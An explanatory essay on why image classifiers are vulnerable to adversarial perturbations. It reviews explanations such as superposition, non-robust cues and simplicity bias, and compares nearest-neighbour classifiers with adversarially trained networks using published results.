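The gap between people and networks is probably real, although nobody has measured the set of images that people would accept. The participation ratio of 10 describes only photographs in a dataset, and people would also accept a grainy cat as a cat. But with typical CIFAR-10 pixel variation, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every pixel would raise the ratio to only about 30.

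Simpler models can also have class regions that are high-dimensional in this sense. Logistic regression gives a class a probability above 0.9 wherever its score exceeds 2.2, and the points that meet this condition fill one side of a flat boundary. That region extends in nearly every direction, so its participation ratio should be close to the maximum.

### Features that share dimensions

The superposition explanation concerns how a network represents features, which here means patterns that correspond to directions in the list of numbers a layer produces. A layer that produces 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and they use the term "interference" for the effect of one feature on the reading of another.

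Let h be the layer's output, and let feature i have strength a and direction v, a vector of length 1. Reading off feature j then gives

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The interference in the reading for feature j is the sum of the other features' activations, each multiplied by its overlap with j. It usually stays small because ordinary images activate few features at once, but an attacker can choose a combination that ordinary images never produce. Suppose that 100 other features each overlap with j by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for j by 1, although j itself hasn't changed. Small changes to a network's internal features add up in the same way as small changes to the pixels in a linear classifier.

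Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task with a known rule. Each input contains several numbers that count as evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A two-layer linear network compresses the input to m numbers, then computes k class scores from them. When m is smaller than k, the classes have to share dimensions. Because the rule is known, the team could check that a perturbation had changed the network's prediction but not the correct label.

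From the network's weights, they derived the perturbation that best moves an input from one class to another. The perturbations found with PGD pointed in nearly the same direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0.00 for a random direction. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gradients of a linear network come directly from the same weights.

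A more informative test removed the superposition by setting m equal to k. In that case, 1,000 attempts at each tested budget produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct label. With m fixed, adding classes steadily reduced robust accuracy. When the team forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

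Stevinson and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between networks trained from different random starting points, using 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features in different ways, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs tended to be active in pairs, 33% transferred. When the activity of all the classes followed a common cyclic pattern, nearly every network learned the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Two arrangements that differ only by a rotation have identical overlaps between features, so the same change to the input is optimal against both.

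They also trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the class scores. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation meant to turn a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between classes. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions for 10 classes, and 0.16 when it had 10. Accuracy on unperturbed images was 58.7% in the narrow version, against 89.3% in the wide one.

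In networks without the narrow layer, a stronger penalty on the weights pushed the class information into fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. The correlation of 0.14 under the weakest penalty is a problem for superposition as a general explanation, because it means that overlaps between the classes predicted very little about the attacks. Overlaps in earlier layers might predict more.

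*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) found about twice as much interference between features in non-robust networks as in robust ones. But interference may not be the root cause of vulnerability. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which a small perturbation can reverse, leaving it with fewer features to pack together. The dropped features had more interference on average than the retained ones. On this account, part of the drop in superposition is a side effect of becoming robust.

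### Noise, transfer and human vision

Sutton and colleagues' geometry explains noise resistance best, and it can be combined with the other explanations. In a network with superposition, the effects of random noise on interfering features would mostly cancel, as they do across a linear classifier's pixels. High-dimensional perceptual manifolds are also compatible with noise resistance, because a set can extend in almost every direction and still have a small volume, which makes it hard to hit by chance. Two classes can't both have a probability above 0.9 on the same image, so with ten classes, the sets of images above that threshold each take up at most a tenth of the cube on average.

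Transfer is harder to explain by geometry alone. Concentration would put errors near almost every image for each classifier, but different classifiers could make their errors in different places. Similarly, a high-dimensional "cat" region doesn't imply that the same small perturbation will reach it in two networks. Superposition explains more, because it predicts when networks will share such perturbations, but it can't account for all transfer. Papernot and colleagues' perturbations transferred easily from logistic regression to a decision tree, and neither model has hidden features that could interfere. Those models do share the data they learned from, which also determined how much transfer Stevinson and colleagues saw.

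Human robustness is stronger evidence against concentration as a complete explanation than against the other accounts, because the concentration argument applies to people too. Salvatore and colleagues' account allows for human robustness, since people may accept a much narrower set of images as cats, but it doesn't explain how human vision does this. The brain may also use superposition, representing more features than it has separate directions for, but Stevinson and colleagues' experiments don't address how human vision would then avoid the interference.

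Of these explanations, only superposition would give simpler methods an advantage, because a classifier that works directly on pixels doesn't have to compress its features into a narrow layer. But Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and linear classifiers are vulnerable without it. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled softmax regression on MNIST almost every time, even though it computes ten class scores from 784 pixels and so has far more dimensions than classes.

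## Reliance on statistical cues that people ignore

Superposition concerns how a network stores its features, while another explanation of adversarial perturbations concerns which features it learns. Many patterns in a set of photographs correlate with the labels, and some have little to do with the objects shown. In his Carnegie Mellon University notes, Shalizi describes a captioning system that reported sheep on an empty green mountainside, probably because such landscapes in its training pictures nearly always contained animals. He also cites a study of networks that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays. Different diseases tended to come from different hospitals and machines, and the networks gave a lot of weight to the hospital and machine details printed on each X-ray.

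A cue like this works well on test images from the same source as the training images, but fails when something alters it. If some cues are too faint for people to see, an attacker can alter them without changing what the picture shows.

### Removing fine detail

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, changed the statistics of images while trying to keep the objects recognisable. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad, low-frequency gradations to fine, high-frequency detail. One of their filters removed the finest waves, which on CIFAR-10 left about 37% of the total. The other removed a random tenth of all waves, the same ones in every image. They trained networks on each version and on all versions together, then tested every network on all three. The error rates for a 200-layer network on CIFAR-10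 were:

| Training images | Tested on originals | Tested without fine detail | Tested without random waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Without fine detail | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Without random waves | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three versions | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

The second row shows that a network can tell the classes apart without the fine detail. But the network trained on ordinary images depended on that detail, because its error rate more than quadrupled without it. Depth made little difference, since the gap between the best and worst test sets in the first row was 18 points with 200 layers and 20 points with 92.

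Training on all three versions closed most of the gap. Jo and Bengio doubted that this taught the network any higher-level concepts, and compared it to adversarial training, which may protect only against the kind of perturbation used in training. They judged by eye that the filtered images were still recognisable, but did not measure how accurately people classified them. The effect was smaller on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where removing fine detail lowered the 200-layer network's accuracy by only 6.4 points.

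### Small patches and texture

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNet, a network that cannot use the overall shape of an object. It processes an image of 224 by 224 pixels in patches up to 33 pixels square, about 2% of the image. For each patch, the network computes 2,048 features, and a linear classifier turns them into a score for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. BagNet then averages each class's scores over all patches and picks the class with the highest average, so the positions of the patches don't affect the result.

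BagNet's five best guesses included the correct class for 87.6% of images with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, the latter being about AlexNet's level. Older methods that counted local features without deep learning had reached at most 75%. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported 86.4% for the 33-pixel BagNet and 92.9% for ResNet-50, the standard network from which Brendel and Bethge derived BagNet.

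Small patches therefore contain nearly enough information to classify ImageNet photographs, though standard networks might rely on other information. Brendel and Bethge tested this on VGG-16 by scrambling photographs into textures that keep the local features but destroy the overall shape. People find such images much harder to recognize, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. When they masked two areas more than 30 pixels apart, VGG-16's scores changed by nearly the sum of the changes from masking each area alone. Deeper and more accurate networks combined distant parts of the image more, so they resemble BagNet less.

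BagNet's cues are easy to see. It often recognises a tench, a large fish, by the fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and neural networks rely more on shape or texture to classify images. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks sorted them into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

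The preference for texture depends heavily on the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. It also coped better with nearly every distortion they tried, though not with blur. These distortions were general and were not chosen by an attacker.

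### Newer networks and doubts about the score

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) put the usual shape score of networks at 0.2 to 0.4, against about 0.96 for adults and 0.90 for four-year-olds. They trained networks on images that began blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless and gradually became clearer, as a child's sight does. On 1.5 million images, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had a shape score of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99%. One version of the new training raised the score to 0.70 and the accuracy to 65.03%, and another reached a score of 0.90. In a smaller experiment, the gradual increase in contrast contributed most to the shape score, giving 0.73 on its own, while blur alone gave 0.41. They also report greater resistance to adversarial attacks.

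One study tested several large models on abstract shapes hidden in the layout of natural scenes. GPT-4o identified the shape in 15.17% of images, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.24% and Llama 4 Scout in 12.47%, even though they were prompted to look for one. The best specially trained network identified it in 36.21%. These large models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. But *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) still finds that standard image encoders favour texture, and that adding guidance from language during training made them rely more on shape.

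Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the shape score is a ratio, so it does not show how often a network recognises shapes. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The usual test also ignores any answer outside the chosen categories. When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 ImageNet labels, convolutional networks named the shape in an average of 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. With restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. Restricting the labels therefore raises the shape score from about 16% to 40%.

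Style transfer does not always produce a fair test of shape against texture either. In one image, an elephant texture hides the keyboard shape it is meant to conflict with. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the conflicting texture from the background and left it on the object. This raised the shape scores of standard networks about as much as training on repainted images had. The evidence that standard networks rely on texture more than people do is still strong, because it comes from several kinds of test. The exact percentages, and rankings based on small differences between them, are much less reliable.

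### Confident answers to unrecognisable images

If a network responds to a few telling patterns, an image may need only those patterns to get a confident label. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for such images. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each class, makes random changes to one of them, and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the current best for any class in which the network gives it higher confidence.

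On MNIST, fewer than 50 rounds produced unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder. When the algorithm changed each pixel value independently, the images looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds, AlexNet's median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, though it exceeded 99% for 45 of them. A second version of the algorithm generated patterns with repetition and symmetry, and reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

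The regular patterns often contained a recognisable feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, or blue water and an orange patch for a starfish. Removing some of the repeated elements usually lowered the network's confidence slightly. A network that recognised the whole object should not become more confident when an image contains extra copies of one part. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the MNIST network to put such images into a separate class, but the search found new images that fooled it.

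These images, like the striped "school bus" that Marcus mentions, are not adversarial perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues made tiny changes that altered the label, while Nguyen and colleagues made huge changes that did not. Shalizi treats these findings as opposites in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. A defence against tiny changes may not help with huge ones. Communications of the ACM reports work by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and others in which adversarially trained networks seemed more likely to give completely different images the same label.

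A linear classifier can make the same mistake. For example, it might have 784 pixel weights, half of them +0.05 and half −0.05, and no constant term. An image that is white wherever the weight is positive and black elsewhere scores 392 × 0.05 = 19.6, which logistic regression converts to a confidence of over 99.9999%. If the signs of the weights are scattered, the image looks like static.

### Training a network on perturbations alone

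None of these experiments shows that small perturbations work by altering predictive patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, designed one that does. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

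for some positive ρ, and robustly useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|v\|\le\epsilon}\ y\,f(x+v)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

for some positive γ. A useful feature that fails the second test is a non-robust feature. For example, take 784 inputs that each average +0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their scaled sum has a usefulness of 0.94. An attacker who can shift every input by 0.1 turns this into −0.94, so the sum now points to the wrong class as reliably as it used to point to the right one. Ilyas contrasted such faint patterns with a dog's floppy ear, which still indicates a dog after small changes to its pixels.

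The experiment has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog.
3. Perturb the image slightly until the network gives it the target label. To a person, it still shows a dog.
4. Relabel the perturbed image as a cat. Nearly the whole training set now looks mislabelled.
5. Train a new network on these images and labels, then test it on ordinary, unperturbed test images with their correct labels.

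Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes either at random or by a fixed rule that assigned every image of one class to the same other class. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
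| Perturbed, target class set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If perturbations were meaningless glitches of the first network, the second network could not have learned anything about real cats from them. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The results with the fixed rule are lower, but I find them more convincing because the visible objects in that training set are consistently paired with the wrong labels. A network that learned from those objects would label every ordinary dog "cat" and score close to zero. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have learned patterns that the perturbations added and that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class.

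Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They started from unrelated images and adjusted each one until it produced the same activations as a chosen training image in the last feature layer of an adversarially trained network. A network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted images had some robustness on the original test set. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one, the network trained on the resulting images had almost no robustness.

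The same idea could explain why perturbations transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data, a perturbation that alters those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images against a ResNet-50, relabelled them, and trained five other kinds of network on them. The kinds that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations after ordinary training.

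### Replies to the experiment

One reply was that, with random targets, a perturbation might add a faint but visible trace of the target class, which the new network might learn from. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Leakage can't easily explain the results with the fixed rule, where relying on visible features would lead the network to the wrong answer.

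Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are "bugs", with perturbations that carry no useful patterns. He constructed examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one sufficient cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are useful more generally. Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained to predict labels, so they could be shortcuts of little use for other purposes.

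Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks thought the finding was a special case of a well-known problem, that models pick up superficial correlations and fail when the data changes. In their view, an attacker looks for the worst such change. They mentioned networks that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only high-frequency detail, in images that looked plain grey to people. They also warned that adversarial training can replace one weakness with another. It improved resistance to fine-grained noise but lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. They wanted researchers to test models on many kinds of altered data instead of concentrating on tiny perturbations.

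Their link between noise and attacks is compatible with the finding that networks tolerate far more random noise than adversarial change, provided the noise still causes occasional errors. If the decision boundary is flat, as in a linear classifier, and random noise flips a CIFAR-10 image's label only 1% of the time, then an adversarial change about 1/24 as long as the noise is enough to flip it.

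Ilyas and colleagues agreed that models should withstand a wider range of changes, but disputed most researchers' view that sensitivity to noise was a defect that better models would lose. If the sensitive patterns predict the label, a more accurate model may still rely on them. Oscar Deniz, of the University of Castilla-La Mancha, told Communications of the ACM that the fault lies in current forms of machine learning and not in the data. The patterns can be predictive and the learning methods still be at fault, because people see the same photographs without depending on these patterns.

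### Using only the simplest cue

Networks may ignore a robust cue even when it predicts the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) with artificial data in which any single coordinate determines the class. In one dataset, a single threshold on the first coordinate separates the classes. On each of the other coordinates, the classes alternate across five bands, so a classifier needs several thresholds.

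After training, Shah and colleagues scrambled either the simple coordinate or all the complex ones. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Scrambling the simple coordinate reduced AUC to 0.5, the same as random guessing, while scrambling all the complex coordinates left it at a perfect 1.0. The networks had ignored every complex coordinate, and adding more of them made no difference. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

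A network that uses only one cue loses the robustness that the others could add. Suppose the classes differ by at least 0.2 on each of 50 coordinates. A classifier that uses only one coordinate can have an L2 margin of 0.1, while one that uses all 50 could have a margin of 0.1 × √50, or about 0.71.

The main weakness of this evidence is its artificial data. Shah and colleagues also joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 pictures, where the digit is the simpler cue, but natural photographs have no predefined set of separate features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this reliance on artificial data to the lack of a general definition of a feature. They propose a rigorous definition of simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than modern image networks.

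### Would a simpler classifier use safer cues?

These experiments support the criticism that networks often rely on simple cues, but they do not show that a simple classifier would be safer. A linear model trained on Shah and colleagues' data could do little except use the one coordinate on which a single threshold separates the classes. The networks were fragile because they behaved like this simpler model, which could not use the other coordinates properly even if its training rewarded it for doing so.

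In the theoretical part of their paper, Ilyas and colleagues use a standard statistical method. They model each class as a Gaussian distribution and fit the means and the shared covariance by maximum likelihood, which gives a linear classifier. Suppose one measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The fitted classifier gives the second measurement 1,000 times the weight of the first, because it separates the classes almost perfectly. A change of just over 0.1 in that measurement is then enough to change the classification of a typical example. The model has no hidden layers and fits the data well, but ordinary fitting doesn't account for how easily an attacker can shift the second measurement.

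BagNet is only partly a simple method, because it learns its patch features in layers, but its final step just adds up local evidence. This makes it depend more on texture than a standard network does. Geirhos and colleagues trained both kinds of network on their repainted ImageNet pictures, in which texture is no longer informative. ResNet-50 had the right class among its five best guesses for 79.0% of the repainted test images, compared with 48.9% for BagNet with 33-pixel patches and 10.0% for BagNet with 9-pixel patches. BagNet's simpler rule mostly kept it from learning to use shape instead of texture, which the more flexible ResNet-50 could do.

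One advantage of a simple classifier is that people can inspect it. Someone who sees a large weight on the corner of an X-ray where the hospital's name appears can remove that corner from the data. Unless someone does this, the hospital's name would be as useful to logistic regression as to a deep network.

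## Nearest-neighbour classifiers

The critics' strongest example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an image the label of the closest training image, usually measured by L2 distance. Many of its answers provably stay the same under small changes to the image, and in one large comparison it beat adversarially trained networks when the attacker could make large changes, as measured by L2 distance.

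### The distance guarantee

Let a be the distance from a test image x to the closest training image of the right class, and let b be the distance to the closest one of any wrong class. The rule is right if b is larger than a. By the triangle inequality, a change v can alter the distance from x to any fixed image by at most the length of v. After the change, therefore,

$$\text{distance to the right class}\le a+\|v\|_2,\qquad \text{distance to the wrong classes}\ge b-\|v\|_2$$

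The right class is certain to stay closer as long as a + ‖v‖ is less than b − ‖v‖, which means that

$$\|v\|_2<\frac{b-a}{2}=\frac{\delta}{2}$$

where delta is the difference between the two distances. If the distances are 6 and 8, delta is 2, and no change shorter than 1 can flip the label.

This guarantee assumes the worst possible arrangement of the three images. To make x closer to the wrong-class image than to the right-class one, an attacker has to push it across the plane midway between them. If those two images are a distance D apart, x lies at a distance of

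$$\frac{b^2-a^2}{2D}$$

from that plane. With distances of 6 and 8 and the neighbours 10 apart, this is (64 − 36)/20 = 1.4, so the attacker needs a change 40% longer than the guarantee suggests. The two figures agree only when the neighbours are 14 apart, with x on the straight line between them. If both neighbours lie in the same direction from x, they are only 2 apart and the plane is 7 away.

The guarantee is much weaker for an L-infinity budget, because Delta has to exceed 2ε√d, twice the L2 length of the largest permitted change. On CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255, the closest wrong-class image has to be at least 3.48 farther away in L2 distance than the closest right-class one.

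Each training image is at distance zero from itself, so its guarantee is half the distance to the nearest training image of another class. If no two training images of different classes are close together, the rule withstands every small change to every training image without being trained to.

### How large the margins really are

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, were the first to compute the exact margin of a nearest-neighbour rule at a practical speed. Each MNIST test digit involves about 54,000 optimisation problems, one per wrong-class training image, but a bound based on the midway planes rules out nearly all of them, leaving an average of 2.5 to solve.

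For 100 correctly classified MNIST digits, the average margin was 1.49 in L2 distance. The bound, which requires solving none of the problems, guaranteed an average of 1.37. Earlier attacks had made the rule look safer than it is because they needed larger changes. Moving each digit in a straight line towards a nearby training digit of another class took an average change of 1.85, and moving it towards the average image of another class took 4.56.

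An average margin of 1.49 is not obviously better than a network's. Szegedy and colleagues fooled two plain MNIST networks with distortions that averaged about 1.6 and 1.8 in L2 length. The networks' true margins were probably smaller, and those figures are for training digits, not test digits. Still, the exact figure for nearest neighbours makes a large advantage in L2 distance on MNIST unlikely.

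The advantage is clearer under an L-infinity budget. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared nearest neighbours with a small convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothing), allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1.

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Network | 98.93% | at most 18.32% |
| MNIST | Nearest neighbour | 96.59% | 72.94% |
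| Fashion-MNIST | Network | 90.64% | at most 18.15% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Nearest neighbour | 76.53% | 21.75% |

The MNIST result supports the critics, because nearest neighbours had much higher robust accuracy than the network and only slightly lower clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, their robust accuracy was less than four points above the network's upper limit, and their clean accuracy was 14 points lower. The network was also a weak baseline, because its results look like those of a network trained with no attempt to make it robust. The team did not claim that nearest neighbours were the better model, and warned that they make too many errors on clean images from harder sets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

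Voting among several neighbours might increase the margins, but the evidence doesn't settle this. For telling 8s from 0s, the average margin with one neighbour was between 2.27 and 2.49. With nine neighbours, the team could only place it between 2.18 and 3.79.

### What more training data would do

In a finite training set, the closest image of the correct class may be far from x just because the set has few images like x. Statisticians therefore study what happens as the training set grows without limit. The result depends on whether the classes overlap, meaning that some inputs could carry either label.

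Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, proved that in a region where both labels occur, the robustness of any rule that uses a fixed number of neighbours shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Suppose that 90% of the examples in some region are cats and 10% are dogs, at random. A single-neighbour rule is right about 82% of the time there, fairly close to the best possible 90%. But with enough data, every cat image has a dog image very close by, and an attacker only has to move the cat image next to it to change the prediction.

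Voting among three neighbours only delays the problem until the data are denser. The chance that all three neighbours of a given point are dogs is one in a thousand. Once the data are dense enough to provide 5,000 separate places to look within the attacker's reach, the probability that at least one of them has three dogs as its neighbours is over 99%. A mislabelled training image similarly harms the single-neighbour rule, because the points closest to it get its wrong label.

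The number of neighbours therefore has to grow with the training set. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that if it grows at least as fast as

$$\sqrt{d\,n\log n}$$

where n is the number of training examples and d the number of dimensions, the rule becomes as robust as the Bayes optimal classifier, which always picks the likelier label. For CIFAR-10, ignoring the constants in the theorem, this expression comes to about 41,000 neighbours out of 50,000 training images. A vote that large would mostly count how common each class is. The team acknowledged that such numbers are too high to use, and left open whether a smaller number would do.

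The Bayes optimal classifier isn't always a good target either. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) considers data in which the likelier label alternates over distances shorter than the attacker's budget. The Bayes optimal classifier follows every switch, so an attacker can fool it everywhere and its robust accuracy is zero. If both labels are equally common, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust accuracy of 50%.

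The same paper shows that the nearest-neighbour rule does better when the classes don't overlap. If every example is more than 2r away from every example of the other class, the rule's robust accuracy at any budget below r approaches 100% as the training set grows. The closest training image of the correct class ends up very close to x, while the closest one of the wrong class stays more than 2r away. A vote that gives closer examples more weight has the same property if the weights fall fast enough with distance.

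This result doesn't hold for all simple methods. A histogram classifier divides the space into boxes, takes a majority vote within each box and gives a default answer in empty ones. With enough data, it becomes as accurate as possible on unaltered examples. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give an example in which one class lies between 0 and 0.25 on a line and the other between 0.5 and 1. The box from 0.25 to 0.5 stays empty, and its default answer is the second class. An attacker who can move examples by up to 0.1 can push any example between 0.15 and 0.25 into that box, so the robust accuracy stays at 80%, even though the gap between the classes is wide enough for 100%.

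They also tested both methods on a standard artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. With clearly separated crescents and a budget of 0.1, the robust accuracy of nearest neighbours rose towards 100% as they added data, while that of the histogram settled at about 50%. They then made the crescents overlap and pruned the training set, removing as few examples as possible to leave a gap between the classes. The robust accuracy of nearest neighbours then settled at about 80%. They proved that, with enough training data, pruning followed by the nearest-neighbour rule reaches the best robust accuracy any classifier could have on the data.

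### How much data is enough

Photographs of cats and dogs are probably well separated at the usual perturbation budgets, since people can still tell them apart after any change that small. The theory for separated classes therefore seems to favour nearest neighbours. But the theory assumes an unlimited training set, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) shows how far real training sets could be from that limit.

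They assume that some classifier withstands L-infinity changes of delta, and they cut the space of possible images into small cubes with sides of at most delta. If a new image nearly always shares a cube with some training image, its nearest neighbour is close enough to guarantee the label against changes of delta/2. They prove that

$$n\ge 37\left\lceil\frac{1}{\delta}\right\rceil^{d}$$

training images are enough for the nearest-neighbour rule to reach an average robust accuracy of 99%. To withstand changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, delta is 16/255 and the formula asks for 37 × 16^3072 images, a number about 3,700 digits long.

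This number is always sufficient but not always necessary. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space, so a much smaller number might be enough. But Prach and Lampert describe problems on which no method can avoid this kind of growth. In these problems, each input has many large coordinates, each either +1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate whose sign gives the label. The large coordinates also determine the label, but through a random table with a separate entry for every combination. A linear classifier that uses only the tiny coordinate is always right on unperturbed inputs. But an attacker can always erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to learn the table.

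With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 coordinates, so the table has 2^22, or about 4.2 million, entries. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and no learner can do better than chance on the rest. Even the best learner's average robust accuracy is therefore below 51%, although a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists. This limit applies to both neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The nearest-neighbour rule would do badly even on clean examples, because the tiny coordinate hardly affects its distances.

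### One neighbour against adversarial training

Hagai and Weiss compared nearest-neighbour classifiers with neural networks on 135 two-class problems, one for each of the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They trained the networks with TRADES, an adversarial training method that penalises a network when its output changes under perturbations within the budget. They tuned the settings separately for each problem, trying 600 combinations on each CIFAR-10 pair, and chose the combination with the highest robust accuracy under L-infinity perturbations.

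The budgets in the table are 8/255 (L-infinity) and 1.74 (L2) for CIFAR-10, and 0.3 (L-infinity) and 8.4 (L2) for the other two datasets. All figures are averages over 45 pairs, measured on test images.

| Pairs from | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust, L2 | Robust, L-infinity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbour | 75.1% | 53.0% | 58.8% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, tuned | 92.7% | 27.9% | 73.4% | 50.6% |
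| MNIST | Nearest neighbour | 99.6% | 85.4% | 79.4% | 82.4% |
| MNIST | TRADES, tuned | 99.9% | 0.7% | 97.1% | 48.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Nearest neighbour | 97.4% | 71.2% | 72.7% | 71.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | TRADES, tuned | 97.0% | 2.1% | 79.1% | 40.6% |

The networks did better against the changes they had trained on, and nearest neighbours did better against the L2 changes. Hagai and Weiss base their main conclusion on the last column, where nearest neighbours lead on all three datasets. The networks' lead on CIFAR-10 depended on tuning. With the recommended settings for TRADES, the networks' robust accuracy under L-infinity changes was 58.5%, about the same as for nearest neighbours.

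The nearest-neighbour search was also much quicker to prepare. It took a third of a second, whereas training one network with TRADES on a CIFAR-10 pair took about two hours on a graphics card.

They also downloaded all 69 models then available from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for L-infinity changes and attacked them with the L2 budget of 1.74. Nearest neighbours had higher robust accuracy than almost all of them. One of the leading models had trained on 50 million artificial images as well as the originals, so the small size of CIFAR-10 doesn't fully explain the networks' failure. There seems to be no published reply to these results.

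### Problems with the comparison

Nearest neighbours scored 53.0% on CIFAR-10 under L2 changes, only three points more than a classifier that always gives the same answer would score on two equally common classes. The tuned networks scored 27.9%, which is worse than a constant answer, but neither method is much use at this budget. The same caution applies to the 69 public models. One that Hagai and Weiss use as an illustration scored below 5%, less than the 10% that a constant answer would score on ten classes, so beating such a model at that budget is not a demanding test.

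The networks were also at a disadvantage because they had been trained against a different attack, so the test partly measures how well they resist a stronger attacker than the one used in training. The comparison left out the models on RobustBench's separate leaderboard for L2 perturbations.

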